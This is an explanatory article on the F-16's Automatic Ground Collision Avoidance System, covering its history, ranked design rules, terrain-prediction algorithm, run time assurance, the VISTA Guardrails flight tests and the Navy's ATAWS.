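# The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System and the question of machine takeover in the use of force

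## What the system does and the problem it was built for

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft moments before it would hit the ground, flies it clear and hands control back to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin developed it over about three decades, and the US Air Force has used it on the F-16 since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the recovery manoeuvre, or fly-up, as a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their weight.

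On 5 May 2016 the system did this for a foreign trainee, publicly known only by his call sign, Ocho, who was practising air combat with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was flying a second F-16 nearby. According to Shapiro's article *Point of Recovery* in the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, Ocho blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet dropped from above three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds while O'Sullivan called "recover" over the radio. Less than four seconds before impact, the aircraft rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

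Ocho remembered waking to the word "recover", being confused for a second, seeing the ground approaching and pulling back on the stick. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the fly-up had begun by then. O'Sullivan could not tell from outside whether his student or the software had saved the jet. The two men worked out what had happened after landing, from the recording of the head-up display, the glass panel on which a pilot reads flight data while looking ahead.

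### Controlled flight into terrain

The accident that Ocho escaped is called controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, name two conditions that lead to it. One is G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC), a blackout that happens when hard manoeuvring drains blood from the brain. The other is spatial disorientation, a false sense of which way the aircraft is pointing or moving.

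A pilot may get no warning of either condition. Vision usually narrows before a G-LOC, and according to Shapiro, Ocho's did, but Ocho himself said that he always got tunnel vision and that day got nothing. A US Air Force flight surgeon writing in The Aviationist's *F-16’s automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015) divides disorientation into unrecognised, recognised and incapacitating forms. A pilot with the unrecognised form believes that all is well and so has no reason to correct anything. Lockheed Martin adds two ordinary causes, having too many tasks at once and fixing on a target while losing track of the ground.

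The most commonly cited figures attribute 75 percent of all F-16 pilot fatalities and 26 percent of aircraft losses to controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives both figures for the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Lockheed Martin credits them to Air Force statistics, but neither source gives the years they cover. The dated counts are firmer but cover less. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) quotes a flight-test engineer who counted 34 CFIT accidents in Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, or between two and three aircraft a year, with 24 deaths in total. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) ranks CFIT as the leading cause of death in Air Force fighters and attributes to it a quarter of all the service's fighters destroyed over the previous forty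 years.

In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, NASA project leader Mark Skoog calls CFIT the second-largest cause of F-16 fatalities, but it would have to be the largest if it accounts for three quarters of them. He may have meant accidents, since Griffin and colleagues rank CFIT second among causes of accidents. None of these counts separates G-LOC from disorientation or distraction, so the 75 percent figure covers CFIT as a whole and doesn't show how often each condition was the cause.

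### Why warnings fell short

The Air Force tried warnings first. Skoog says that F-16s had as many as six terrain warning systems and that pilots still flew into the ground. A 2005–06 study for the Defense Department also found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) had not changed despite the added warnings. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) recount that study in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. They credit terrain warnings with a significant cut in CFIT accidents overall but argue that the gains had levelled off.

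Timing was part of the problem. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and fly the escape, and only the last of those steps depends on the aircraft. Fighter pilots routinely fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so an alarm with a comfortable margin goes off repeatedly during intentional manoeuvres. Griffin and colleagues report that pilots learned to ignore such alarms, and Niedober and colleagues report that some pilots switched the systems off. Cutting the margin would reduce the nuisance but leave a slow or distracted pilot too little time to respond.

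A warning does not help a pilot who cannot respond, however much margin it allows. An unconscious pilot does not hear the alarm, and a disoriented one may hear it without knowing which way is up. Even a pilot who is awake and oriented can misread the warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre, especially when the aircraft is already turning hard.

Griffin and colleagues report that neither total nor recent flying experience had any influence on CFIT rates, and that extra training did not prevent the accidents. They conclude that the solution had to be automatic. An automatic recovery does not have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait until a pilot could no longer avoid the crash. This delay keeps it from interfering with a pilot who is deliberately flying low. The case for a takeover therefore rested on the system's speed as well as on pilot incapacity. If blackouts had been the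 only problem, the Air Force might have looked for a way to detect an unconscious pilot. The system it adopted instead monitors the aircraft's path and the terrain, and does not assess the pilot's condition.

### From an attack experiment to a safety system

The laboratory's first research began in 1984, according to the Air Force Materiel Command. It took place on the AFTI/F-16, a modified F-16 on which the US armed services and NASA tested new fighter technology, during a weapons project to develop an aircraft that could steer itself through an attack. General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986), a collection of papers from the project, lists its goals as bombing from a 4–5 g turn as low as 200 feet above the ground, and automatic attack and escape in a head-on gun encounter with another aircraft. The engineers coupled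 the sensors directly to the flight controls to steer more precisely than a human pilot could. One release of the weapons-management software included automatic gun firing.

Flying like that at 200 feet leaves very little room for a fault. Griffin and colleagues describe the first ground-collision protection as a safety measure that made it possible to flight-test the attack system. The takeover that protects pilots therefore began as a safeguard on an automated weapon-delivery system, so the two share a history even though people sometimes treat them as unrelated.

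In February 1986 the same aircraft began flying a recovery system designed specifically for G-LOC and disorientation. The pilot entered a minimum altitude and armed the system. Five seconds before a recovery, a synthetic voice said "pull up" and two chevrons appeared on the head-up display, moving toward each other as the time ran out. When they met, the aircraft rolled its wings level and recovered. The pilot could cancel with a switch or a hard push or pull on the stick. In this version, the minimum altitude was a fixed height above sea level, and the pilot had to set it well above any terrain.

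The low-altitude version could not detect a ridge ahead of the aircraft because it relied on a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below. Digital terrain maps removed that limit. Niedober and colleagues date the change to between 1990 and 1992, and Griffin and colleagues date it to 1992. With a stored map and an accurate position, the software could examine the ground for several miles in any direction.

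By 1996 the American money had run out, and the AFTI/F-16 team looked for partners abroad. Sweden joined because its air force had lost many aircraft and crews to controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) and regularly flew lower than the Americans did, according to The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death*. The first joint flight tests, in 1997, aimed to find how early a fly-up could come before pilots objected. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) lists Sweden's defence procurement agency and the manufacturer Saab among the participants, and names the F-16 and Saab's JAS 39 Gripen as the aircraft that might carry the resulting system.

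A version that worked across the F-16's full range of flight conditions flew in 1998, but the project then stalled. Griffin and colleagues blame the cost of the new hardware each aircraft needed, while Shapiro blames a faulty analysis of accident data. Both could be right, since underestimating the system's benefit would make the hardware look too expensive. In 2001, while the project was stalled, Major Aaron George, a test pilot at Edwards Air Force Base, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in a controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) crash in a jet without the system. George's squadron later proved that the production version worked.

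An order to reduce accidents in general revived the project. On 19 May 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the armed services to halve their mishaps within two years. (Fabara's engineer cites a 75 percent reduction, possibly a later target.) In fiscal 2002, 82 service members had died in aviation accidents, 17 more than the year before, according to *Rumsfeld*, an Air Force news report by Elliott. Also in 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the earlier accident analysis. He found that it listed crashes without the hours flown, so nobody could compute an accident rate from it. When he added the flying hours, he told Shapiro, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to miss the ground or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

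Mapes claimed that Auto-GCAS addressed more than three quarters of fighter deaths and would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft for every dollar spent. He was campaigning for the system, so his figure for the return on investment deserves some caution. The Defense Safety Oversight Council, a Pentagon body, made its own business case in 2005–06, in the study that had found the CFIT rate unchanged. It concluded that fighters could meet Rumsfeld's goal only with Auto-GCAS, and it provided 2.5 million dollars to start a new programme. The hardware objection no longer applied to the newer F-16s, because the Air Force had upgraded them for other reasons between 2000 and 2005 and they could now take Auto-GCAS as a software change.

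According to Shapiro, testing of the updated design ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Thuloweit puts the first installations a year earlier. The older F-16s, about 1,400 of them worldwide in 2012, had analogue flight computers with no software to modify, so they could not use the system without new hardware.

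### Who starts the shift of control

Aircraft have long had autopilots, but Auto-GCAS differs in how it takes control. It performs a system-invoked takeover, which the machine starts when conditions in its own program are met. A person starts an operator-invoked shift of control, for example by selecting an automatic mode.

The F-16 has both system-invoked and pilot-invoked takeover. Alongside Auto-GCAS, the developers fitted a Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a pilot who realises that he is disoriented call for an automatic recovery. According to The Aviationist, it helps only pilots who recognise their trouble and can still operate the control. All other pilots depend on Auto-GCAS, so a system-invoked takeover is most valuable when no one is in a position to ask for it.

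Pilots can still switch Auto-GCAS off, as Lyons and colleagues note, and can end a fly-up at any time, according to Fabara. But an unconscious pilot can do neither, and in that case the last human decision was to leave the system on.

Engineers often use a ten-level scale of automation, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, to describe how a human and a computer divide a job. Niedober and colleagues apply it to Auto-GCAS. At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 7 the computer does the whole job and necessarily tells the human what it did. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the human. Auto-GCAS fits level 7 reasonably well, because any conscious pilot would notice a 5 g pull. The fit is imperfect because the pilot can interrupt the system, so the computer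 doesn't always do the whole job.

The scale ranks systems by who decides and who is informed, regardless of the task. A gun that chose when to fire, fired and then informed its crew could also be at level 7, and it would have lethal authority, the power to decide to use a weapon against a target that may include people. The reasons for building Auto-GCAS are easily applied to such a gun, at least in words: people react too slowly, ignore alarms and are sometimes unable to act. The United States has cited Auto-GCAS in international talks on autonomous weapons.

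A weapon could in principle use the same form of takeover. Auto-GCAS, however, acts on the aircraft it is installed in, for the benefit of the pilot whose controls it takes, under design rules that put doing no harm first. Its record is some evidence for a weapon built the same way if its success depends mainly on the form of the takeover, but very little evidence if its success depends on the task, because the software only ever has to miss the ground.

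## The three ranked design rules and the algorithm that follows them

Griffin and colleagues trace every detailed requirement of Auto-GCAS back to three rules, which they list in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: Auto-GCAS must never be the reason an aircraft crashes.
2. Do not interfere: It must leave pilots free to do the job they are flying.
3. Prevent collisions: It must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

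Niedober and colleagues give the same order in slightly different words: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision. When two rules conflict, the higher one takes priority. If a recovery might damage the aircraft or keep the pilot from doing the job, the software becomes inactive, even if that leaves the pilot to avoid a real collision.

### Why avoiding the crash ranks last

Avoiding collisions ranks last among the three rules. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) concede that this order looks counterintuitive but consider it critical to the system's acceptance. Hobbs had worked on the F-16 design.

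Doing no harm comes first because the aircraft already has a pilot. An F-16 with Auto-GCAS inactive is about as safe as it was before the Air Force installed the software, but if Auto-GCAS acts on bad information, it could cause a crash that would not otherwise happen. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failure in the inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's attitude and motion. If the software used the faulty readings, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

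Not interfering with the mission ranks above preventing a crash because pilots can switch the system off, and it then can't prevent any crashes. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false fly-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version for civil aircraft, adds that repeated unneeded fly-ups could distract or disorient a pilot. A 2011 paper by the programme's engineers, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, ranks preventing a nuisance above recovering the aircraft.

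Rough arithmetic shows how strict the limit on false fly-ups has to be. Griffin and colleagues assume that each F-16 flies 300 hours a year, so an illustrative fleet of 1,000 would fly 300,000 hours a year. If that fleet lost three aircraft a year to controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), it would need a rescue once every 100,000 hours. Even one false fly-up every 10,000 hours would give pilots ten false fly-ups for every real one.

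Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto-GCAS with an elevator door, which requires the opposite choice because it should almost never fail to detect a person in the way. A door that reopens unnecessarily does little harm, since people can usually take the stairs, but an unneeded 5 g pull in the middle of an attack does much more.

The ranking leaves gaps in protection, the largest of which is landing. Every landing is a deliberate descent to the ground, so Auto-GCAS goes into standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear. Griffin and colleagues report that several F-16 operators asked for protection during landing too. A study found that automatic recovery would be hard to integrate in this phase and could easily produce nuisance activations, so the engineers proposed automated landing aids instead. Griffin and colleagues' claim that the system would have prevented all historic F-16 CFIT accidents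 covers only those with the gear up.

This limit affects which crashes the system could have prevented. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Captain William Dubois died in December 2014 after becoming disoriented on a landing approach in the Middle East. A pilot whom Auto-GCAS had saved wrote that earlier installation might have prevented the crash. But if Dubois's landing gear was down, the system would have been in standby.

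Hobbs and colleagues list other situations in which the aircraft should not fly up automatically, including aerial refuelling, flying too slowly, and flying at too high an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). These restrictions come from a simplified public set of requirements, so the real F-16 specification may differ in detail.

### Inaction when the data are doubtful

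A fly-up needs reliable information from several parts of the aircraft, some better protected against failure than others. The program that commands the manoeuvre runs in the flight control computer, which has duplicate channels in case one fails. Designers may place other parts of Auto-GCAS, such as the terrain calculations, on equipment with no duplicate.

To make that arrangement safe, the engineers put System Wide Integrity Monitors inside the flight control system. According to Griffin and colleagues, these check the health of the other components and determine whether an automatic recovery would be safe. Hobbs and colleagues write that such a monitor can look for a regular "heartbeat" signal showing that a component is still running, and can test whether incoming numbers fall within a reasonable range.

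If the monitors detect a fault in something Auto-GCAS depends on, the software does nothing, however close the ground appears to be. It becomes available again once the fault clears. The civil version likewise inhibits itself if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude.

No map or navigation system is exact, so software that did nothing whenever its data were uncertain would never act. The designers allow for ordinary measurement errors of a known size by adding a safety margin to the terrain, which makes the fly-up start slightly earlier. Only faults that make the data untrustworthy stop the system from acting.

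### From position to fly-up

The software repeats the same calculation throughout the flight. It first combines satellite positioning with inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before takeoff.

It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a fly-up started now, rather than the path it is currently flying. This is much of the reason the system tolerates aggressive flying. A pilot diving to fire at a ground target is always on a path that meets the ground, but Auto-GCAS does not intervene as long as a recovery begun at that moment would still clear the terrain. A flight-test engineer quoted by Airforce Technology names strafing and low-level flight as manoeuvres the design had to avoid interrupting.

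FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes how the civil version makes such a prediction. The inputs include position, altitude, bank angle, speed, wind, weight and air density. The output is a series of points, each with a latitude, a longitude, an altitude and an estimate of its uncertainty. Engineers build the prediction model from simulated or real recoveries, then check it against recoveries they didn't use to build it.

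The height that a recovery needs depends heavily on speed and dive angle. A simple model treats the aircraft as a point with its wings already level, flying at a constant speed *V* and diving at an angle *γ* below the horizon. If it pulls *n* times the force of gravity, the height it loses before levelling off is

(*V*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, a 5 g pull uses about 1,000 feet. At 600 knots it uses about 2,250 feet. The real figure is higher because the aircraft may first have to roll upright and the pull takes time to build.

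A fixed trigger altitude would therefore start the recovery too late in a fast, steep dive or too early in a gentle one. The engineers who adapted the system for the F-22 accepted that compromise. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they kept the automatic recovery manoeuvres but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

The F-16 software next selects the relevant terrain. In straight flight it scans a fan-shaped area that widens ahead of the aircraft. In a turn the fan leans into the turn, and in a steep dive the software scans an octagon because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each. Griffin and colleagues explain that this reduces the map to a two-dimensional profile of the ground ahead. The simplification is cautious because the software treats a peak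 near the edge of a strip as if it lay directly on the aircraft's path.

The next step adds a safety margin, the terrain clearance buffer. In the civil version, it covers errors in the aircraft's measured position and motion, the predicted recovery, the terrain map, and timing, since the aircraft loses height while the computers process and send the command. Together these come to only a couple of hundred feet. For the F-16, Niedober and colleagues express the buffer as time, about 1.5 seconds, based on flight tests with pilots.

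The software can now compare the recovery path with the terrain. In the notation of the civil version, a recovery becomes necessary when, for at least one point *i* on the predicted path,

*a*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ < *B*.

Here *a*ᵢ is the aircraft's predicted altitude at that point, *t*ᵢ is the height of the highest mapped ground in the area around it, and *B* is the terrain clearance buffer. Suppose *B* is 200 feet. If the smallest predicted clearance during the recovery is 210 feet, the software waits. If the next calculation puts it at 195 feet, the condition is met.

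The F-16's published logic is essentially the same, although the civil code is a separate program. Griffin and colleagues describe a system that requests a fly-up whenever any part of the predicted path touches the terrain profile, and Hobbs and colleagues specify a profile with buffers. A fly-up begins only if the inequality is met, the integrity monitors detect no fault, and no restriction, such as the one for landing, is in force.

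When all these conditions are met, a program called the flight control coupler takes over. It sends roll, pitch and yaw commands to the flight controls and can cancel the pilot's inputs. The coupler keeps control until the software calculates that the aircraft will clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. Engineers call this temporary hold a latch. Without one, the software might release the controls as soon as the inequality was no longer true, then take them again a moment later.

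The F-16's system has only one recovery manoeuvre, although software could compute the best escape for each situation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fixed manoeuvre can be verified in advance, needs less computing, and is easier for pilots to understand. The F-16's manoeuvre suits a fighter, which has enough thrust to climb steeply. Slower aircraft often turn better than they climb, so the civil version predicts a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. It waits until all three paths fail the test, then flies the one that failed last. This delays the takeover as long as possible while still leaving an escape.

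### What the pilot can still do

Like the 1986 system, Auto-GCAS warns the pilot before it acts, with converging chevrons on the head-up display and an audible alert, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A pilot who sees the chevrons closing can prevent a takeover by recovering first. The requirements published by Hobbs and colleagues also call for notices when a fly-up starts and ends.

Hobbs and colleagues list the pilot's power to interrupt a fly-up under "do no harm", as protection against a faulty recovery that the monitors have missed. But they list the off switch under "do not interfere", as a concession to missions in which the pilot does not want the system at all.

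The pilot can reduce the system's protection without switching it off. The "norm" setting uses buffers that suit most flying. The "min" setting uses smaller buffers, which give less protection but let the pilot fly very low without nuisance activations. The pilot's choice of setting therefore partly determines the size of *B* in the trigger condition.

A conscious pilot can also help with the recovery. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first pilot credited with a save pulled back on the stick during the fly-up and reached 7 g. He recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than he would have with the automatic manoeuvre alone.

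Because the pilot has the final say, a disoriented pilot may mistake a correct recovery for a dangerous maneuver and override it. The software cannot distinguish that override from a sound one. The designers accepted this risk because the alternative was a system that could prevent a pilot from overriding it even when the pilot was right.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly a takeover can fail without such protections. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when the angle of attack appeared too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor activated it repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The first Auto-GCAS rule exists to prevent such harm. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a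 time and did not compare them, whereas Auto-GCAS has monitors that block a recovery when they find a fault. MCAS could start again after the pilots had corrected for it, and pulling back on the control column did not stop it. The pilots could disable it only by cutting power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals. F-16 pilots train on Auto-GCAS, see a warning before it acts and can override it directly. Boeing added MCAS to adjust how the aircraft handled, whereas Auto-GCAS is meant to rescue an aircraft from an imminent crash.

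### Run time assurance

Auto-GCAS is an example of a design approach called run time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system with four connected parts. A primary controller performs the main task, a monitor checks for danger, a backup controller has a safe response ready, and a switch determines whose commands reach the machine. In the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller and the fly-up is the backup.

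The mathematics depends on the difference between a state that is acceptable now and one that will stay acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, too fast for braking to prevent a crash. The car is still in the constraint set, which contains every state in which it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which it can still avoid hitting the wall.

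For a system like Auto-GCAS, the backup manoeuvre defines the safe set. A state *x* is safe if the aircraft, starting from *x* and flying the recovery, never enters the ground. The switch then follows a simple rule:

- while *x* is safely inside the set, the aircraft follows the pilot's commands;
- when *x* reaches a small margin from the edge, the aircraft follows the backup's commands.

The terrain comparison on the F-16 is a practical way to test this condition. Simulating one recovery from the aircraft's present state is much easier than mapping the whole safe set in advance, which is very difficult for a complex aircraft over varied terrain. But the simulation has to be accurate, and small errors grow as the predicted path gets longer.

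The scheme does not depend on how the primary controller works, so the controller could be a person, ordinary software or a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from data and is very hard to verify). Engineers can prove properties of the monitor and the backup without analysing the rest, and they need not repeat that work whenever the primary controller changes. This matters in civil aviation, where designers of commercial aircraft must show that the most serious failures will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, already sets out this kind of architecture.

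Research on machine pilots has begun to use run-time assurance. Cofer, in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration where a neural network taxied an aircraft under independent monitors. He reports that the architecture kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) considers a harder case, an autonomous wingman that joins formation with a crewed aircraft while a safety system prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a permitted area. The paper is a hazard analysis of a hypothetical flight test, so it identifies what the design would need but gives no evidence that the design works in the air.

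One of the strongest arguments for the F-16's ranking is weaker when the pilot is a machine. When Auto-GCAS shuts itself down, a trained person is usually still flying, but a monitor that shuts itself down over a neural network leaves control with the network, which engineers could not verify. Shutting down is then a much worse response to doubt. Designers of uncrewed aircraft need a fallback that doesn't rely on a pilot, such as the safe circling pattern that Hobbs and colleagues mention for fixed-wing aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run time assurance adds to confidence in the primary controller but cannot replace it.

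Adding more safety limits can create conflicts between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a software boundary around the airspace where it may fly. A system that handles the most urgent danger first could avoid the ground but then cross the geofence. A single system that considers both limits at once can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

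### Safety filters on the VISTA F-16

In September 2024, engineers tested a newer form of run time assurance on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI pilot can also fly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. The system, called Guardrails, enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and position, first separately and then together.

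Auto-GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot to the recovery, whereas Guardrails blends the two. The command sent to the aircraft is

(1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command.

The weight *λ* runs from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup does. The formula is *λ* = e^(−*β* × max(0, *m*)), where *m* measures how much safety margin the backup manoeuvre would leave and *β* sets how sharply the system's influence rises as that margin shrinks. In these tests, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, not a pull-up.

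The test pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, the permitted altitudes were 18,700 to 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried first to climb above that range and then to descend below it. The aircraft stayed within the range, and *λ* never reached 1, so the pilot kept some control throughout. In another test, the pilot flew toward a geofence and then kept trying to roll into it for about 25 seconds, while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the boundary.

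Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but their detailed results include some minor problems. The aircraft briefly exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g because the model oversimplified how the controls respond. It also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control shifted back and forth, and the system began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. More forceful intervention would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control. The model also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a point. The lead author runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology.

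The blending changes how the system meets the second Auto-GCAS rule. The F-16's software avoids impeding the pilot by waiting until the last moment, then taking nearly all the control at once. Guardrails starts earlier and takes only part of the control. This allows sustained flight along a boundary, but it would work less well for a pilot who needs to dive close to the ground without interference.

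These flights are good evidence that a safety filter can restrain a hostile human pilot on a full-size jet, at least when the boundaries are thousands of feet above the ground. Singletary and colleagues also present the system as a supervisor for AI pilots, but a human pilot flew every test. An AI pilot could approach the limits in ways the test pilots did not try.

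## How flight tests set the limit on unwanted activations

Auto-GCAS's second design rule is that it must not interfere with the pilot. Engineers can't build to that rule without knowing when a fly-up starts to count as interference, so the American AFTI/F-16 team and its Swedish partners flew the 1997 tests to measure this.

### The pilots' own limit

Niedober and colleagues describe tests in which pilots flew at terrain in a range of conditions and started a recovery by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety at the moment they pulled. This was a check on timing, since a pilot could easily recover sooner or later than intended. Unusually low anxiety would suggest that the pilot had pulled early, and unusually high anxiety that the pilot had waited too long.

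Neither Niedober and colleagues nor Lyons and colleagues report how many pilots or runs the tests included, or how much the pilots differed from one another. The pilots also flew these recoveries themselves, and the engineers inferred from them what a pilot would accept from a machine. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because people may be less patient with a machine's interruption than with their own caution.

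Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. The 1997 team instead used the time left before the last moment when the aircraft could still escape. They did so because no single height suits every dive, and this measure already accounts for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's turning ability.

The tests produced two criteria for an acceptable recovery. It has to be aggressive, using a large part of the manoeuvring ability the aircraft has at that moment. It also has to be timely, starting late enough that the pilot sees the need for it but early enough to avoid hitting the ground.

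Niedober and colleagues explain the criteria in terms of how a pilot judges an escape. The pilot uses a mental model of what the aircraft can do, looks at the terrain ahead and picks the best way out, then adds a safety buffer for uncertainties such as turbulence, poor visibility or a rapidly changing attitude. On their account, only the aggressive criterion varies between aircraft. A more agile jet can get closer to the ground before its last chance to escape, but pilots want the same margin before that point in any aircraft.

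The team found that a single equation approximated this margin, with a maximum of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment is therefore a nuisance. (The later account by Lyons and colleagues puts the limit at the last possible moment itself. That would leave no margin at all and is probably a slip.)

The nuisance budget is the time between the earliest recovery that pilots accept and the latest one that still clears the ground. The engineers used it for the terrain clearance buffer, the margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery. If those errors had required more than 1.5 seconds, the engineers would have had to either annoy pilots or leave some crashes unprevented.

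The engineers applied the aggressive criterion first. They used flight evaluations and pilots' comments to choose the roll to wings level and 5 g pull, then built the software that determines when to start the maneuver.

### A simplified dive

The simple formula for height lost in a pull shows how little room 1.5 seconds leaves. Take an aircraft with its wings already level, diving at 45 degrees and a constant 250 metres a second (about 490 knots) toward flat ground. A 5 g pull that takes full effect at once loses

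(250² / 9.81) × ln[(5 − cos 45°) / (5 − 1)] ≈ 450 metres.

The aircraft is descending at 250 × sin 45°, or about 177 metres a second, so it loses about 265 metres in 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts below 450 metres is too late, and one that starts above about 715 metres (450 + 265) is earlier than pilots accept.

The same calculation for shallower dives at the same speed gives very different heights:

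| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Height lost in 1.5 seconds | Acceptable starting heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 450 m | 265 m | 450–715 m |
| 20° | 95 m | 128 m | 95–223 m |
| 10° | 24 m | 65 m | 24–89 m |

The three bands do not overlap. A fixed trigger at 715 metres would suit the steepest dive but start a recovery about 14 seconds too soon in the shallowest. With the trigger lowered to 89 metres to suit the shallowest dive, the aircraft would crash in the other two.

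Suppose the aircraft in the 45-degree dive is banked and needs one second to roll upright before it can pull up. It loses roughly another 177 metres in that second, so the latest safe starting height rises from 450 to about 627 metres. The upper limit should also rise from 715 metres, because a pilot recovering by hand would have to roll too. If it didn't, only 88 metres would remain between the two limits. A roll that the software predicts correctly therefore moves the band upward without narrowing it much.

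Errors in the prediction narrow the 265-metre margin. If the roll takes half a second longer than the software expects, the aircraft loses an extra 88 metres. If the pull reaches only 4.5 g, it loses another 62 metres. Ground 30 metres higher than the map shows takes away 30 more. These error sizes are illustrative, and in practice the errors would rarely all go the wrong way together. If they did, they would use up 180 of the 265 metres, leaving about half a second of flight.

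Test pilots use the same kind of measure, called the time safety margin, to judge how dangerous a planned dive is. It is roughly the least time a crew has to notice a mistake before it must recover. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a certification plan sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for light aircraft, gives the thresholds that Air Force testers generally use. A margin of more than 8 seconds is routine, less than 4 is medium risk and less than 2.5 is high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the testers require a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system.

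Pilots therefore begin to accept an automatic recovery at about the point where testers stop relying on the pilot to recover. This match makes the 1997 figure more believable but doesn't strongly confirm it, because both numbers reflect the judgement of professional flight testers, and LeClair and colleagues say that nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities behind the risk categories.

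### The Navy's warning-first system

The US Navy and Marine Corps tested a related system, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS), on their older F/A-18 Hornets between 2023 and 2025, with fielding planned for 2026. ATAWS builds on a warning system that the Hornet already carried. According to *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026), the software continuously predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and gives visual and audible warnings when a crash is close. It levels the wings and pulls up only if the pilot does not respond, then returns control at a safe altitude.

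The Hornet has manual throttles, so ATAWS can move the flight controls but cannot add power. If a pilot blacks out with the engines at low thrust, ATAWS would pull the aircraft up, but without enough thrust to sustain a climb. The Navy may automate the throttle response on the newer Super Hornet and Growler. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), the Navy has asked for an update to those aircraft's own digital map and flight control computers, rather than simply carrying over the Air Force's software.

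Two squadrons flew the ATAWS tests in three phases:

- VX-23, based in Maryland, flew 32 flights to check how the system's logic responded to different dives and recoveries.
- VX-31, based at China Lake in California, flew 16 flights over flat desert and mountains to look for false warnings and unneeded recoveries.
- The squadrons together flew 16 full-performance flights at China Lake over seven consecutive weeks.

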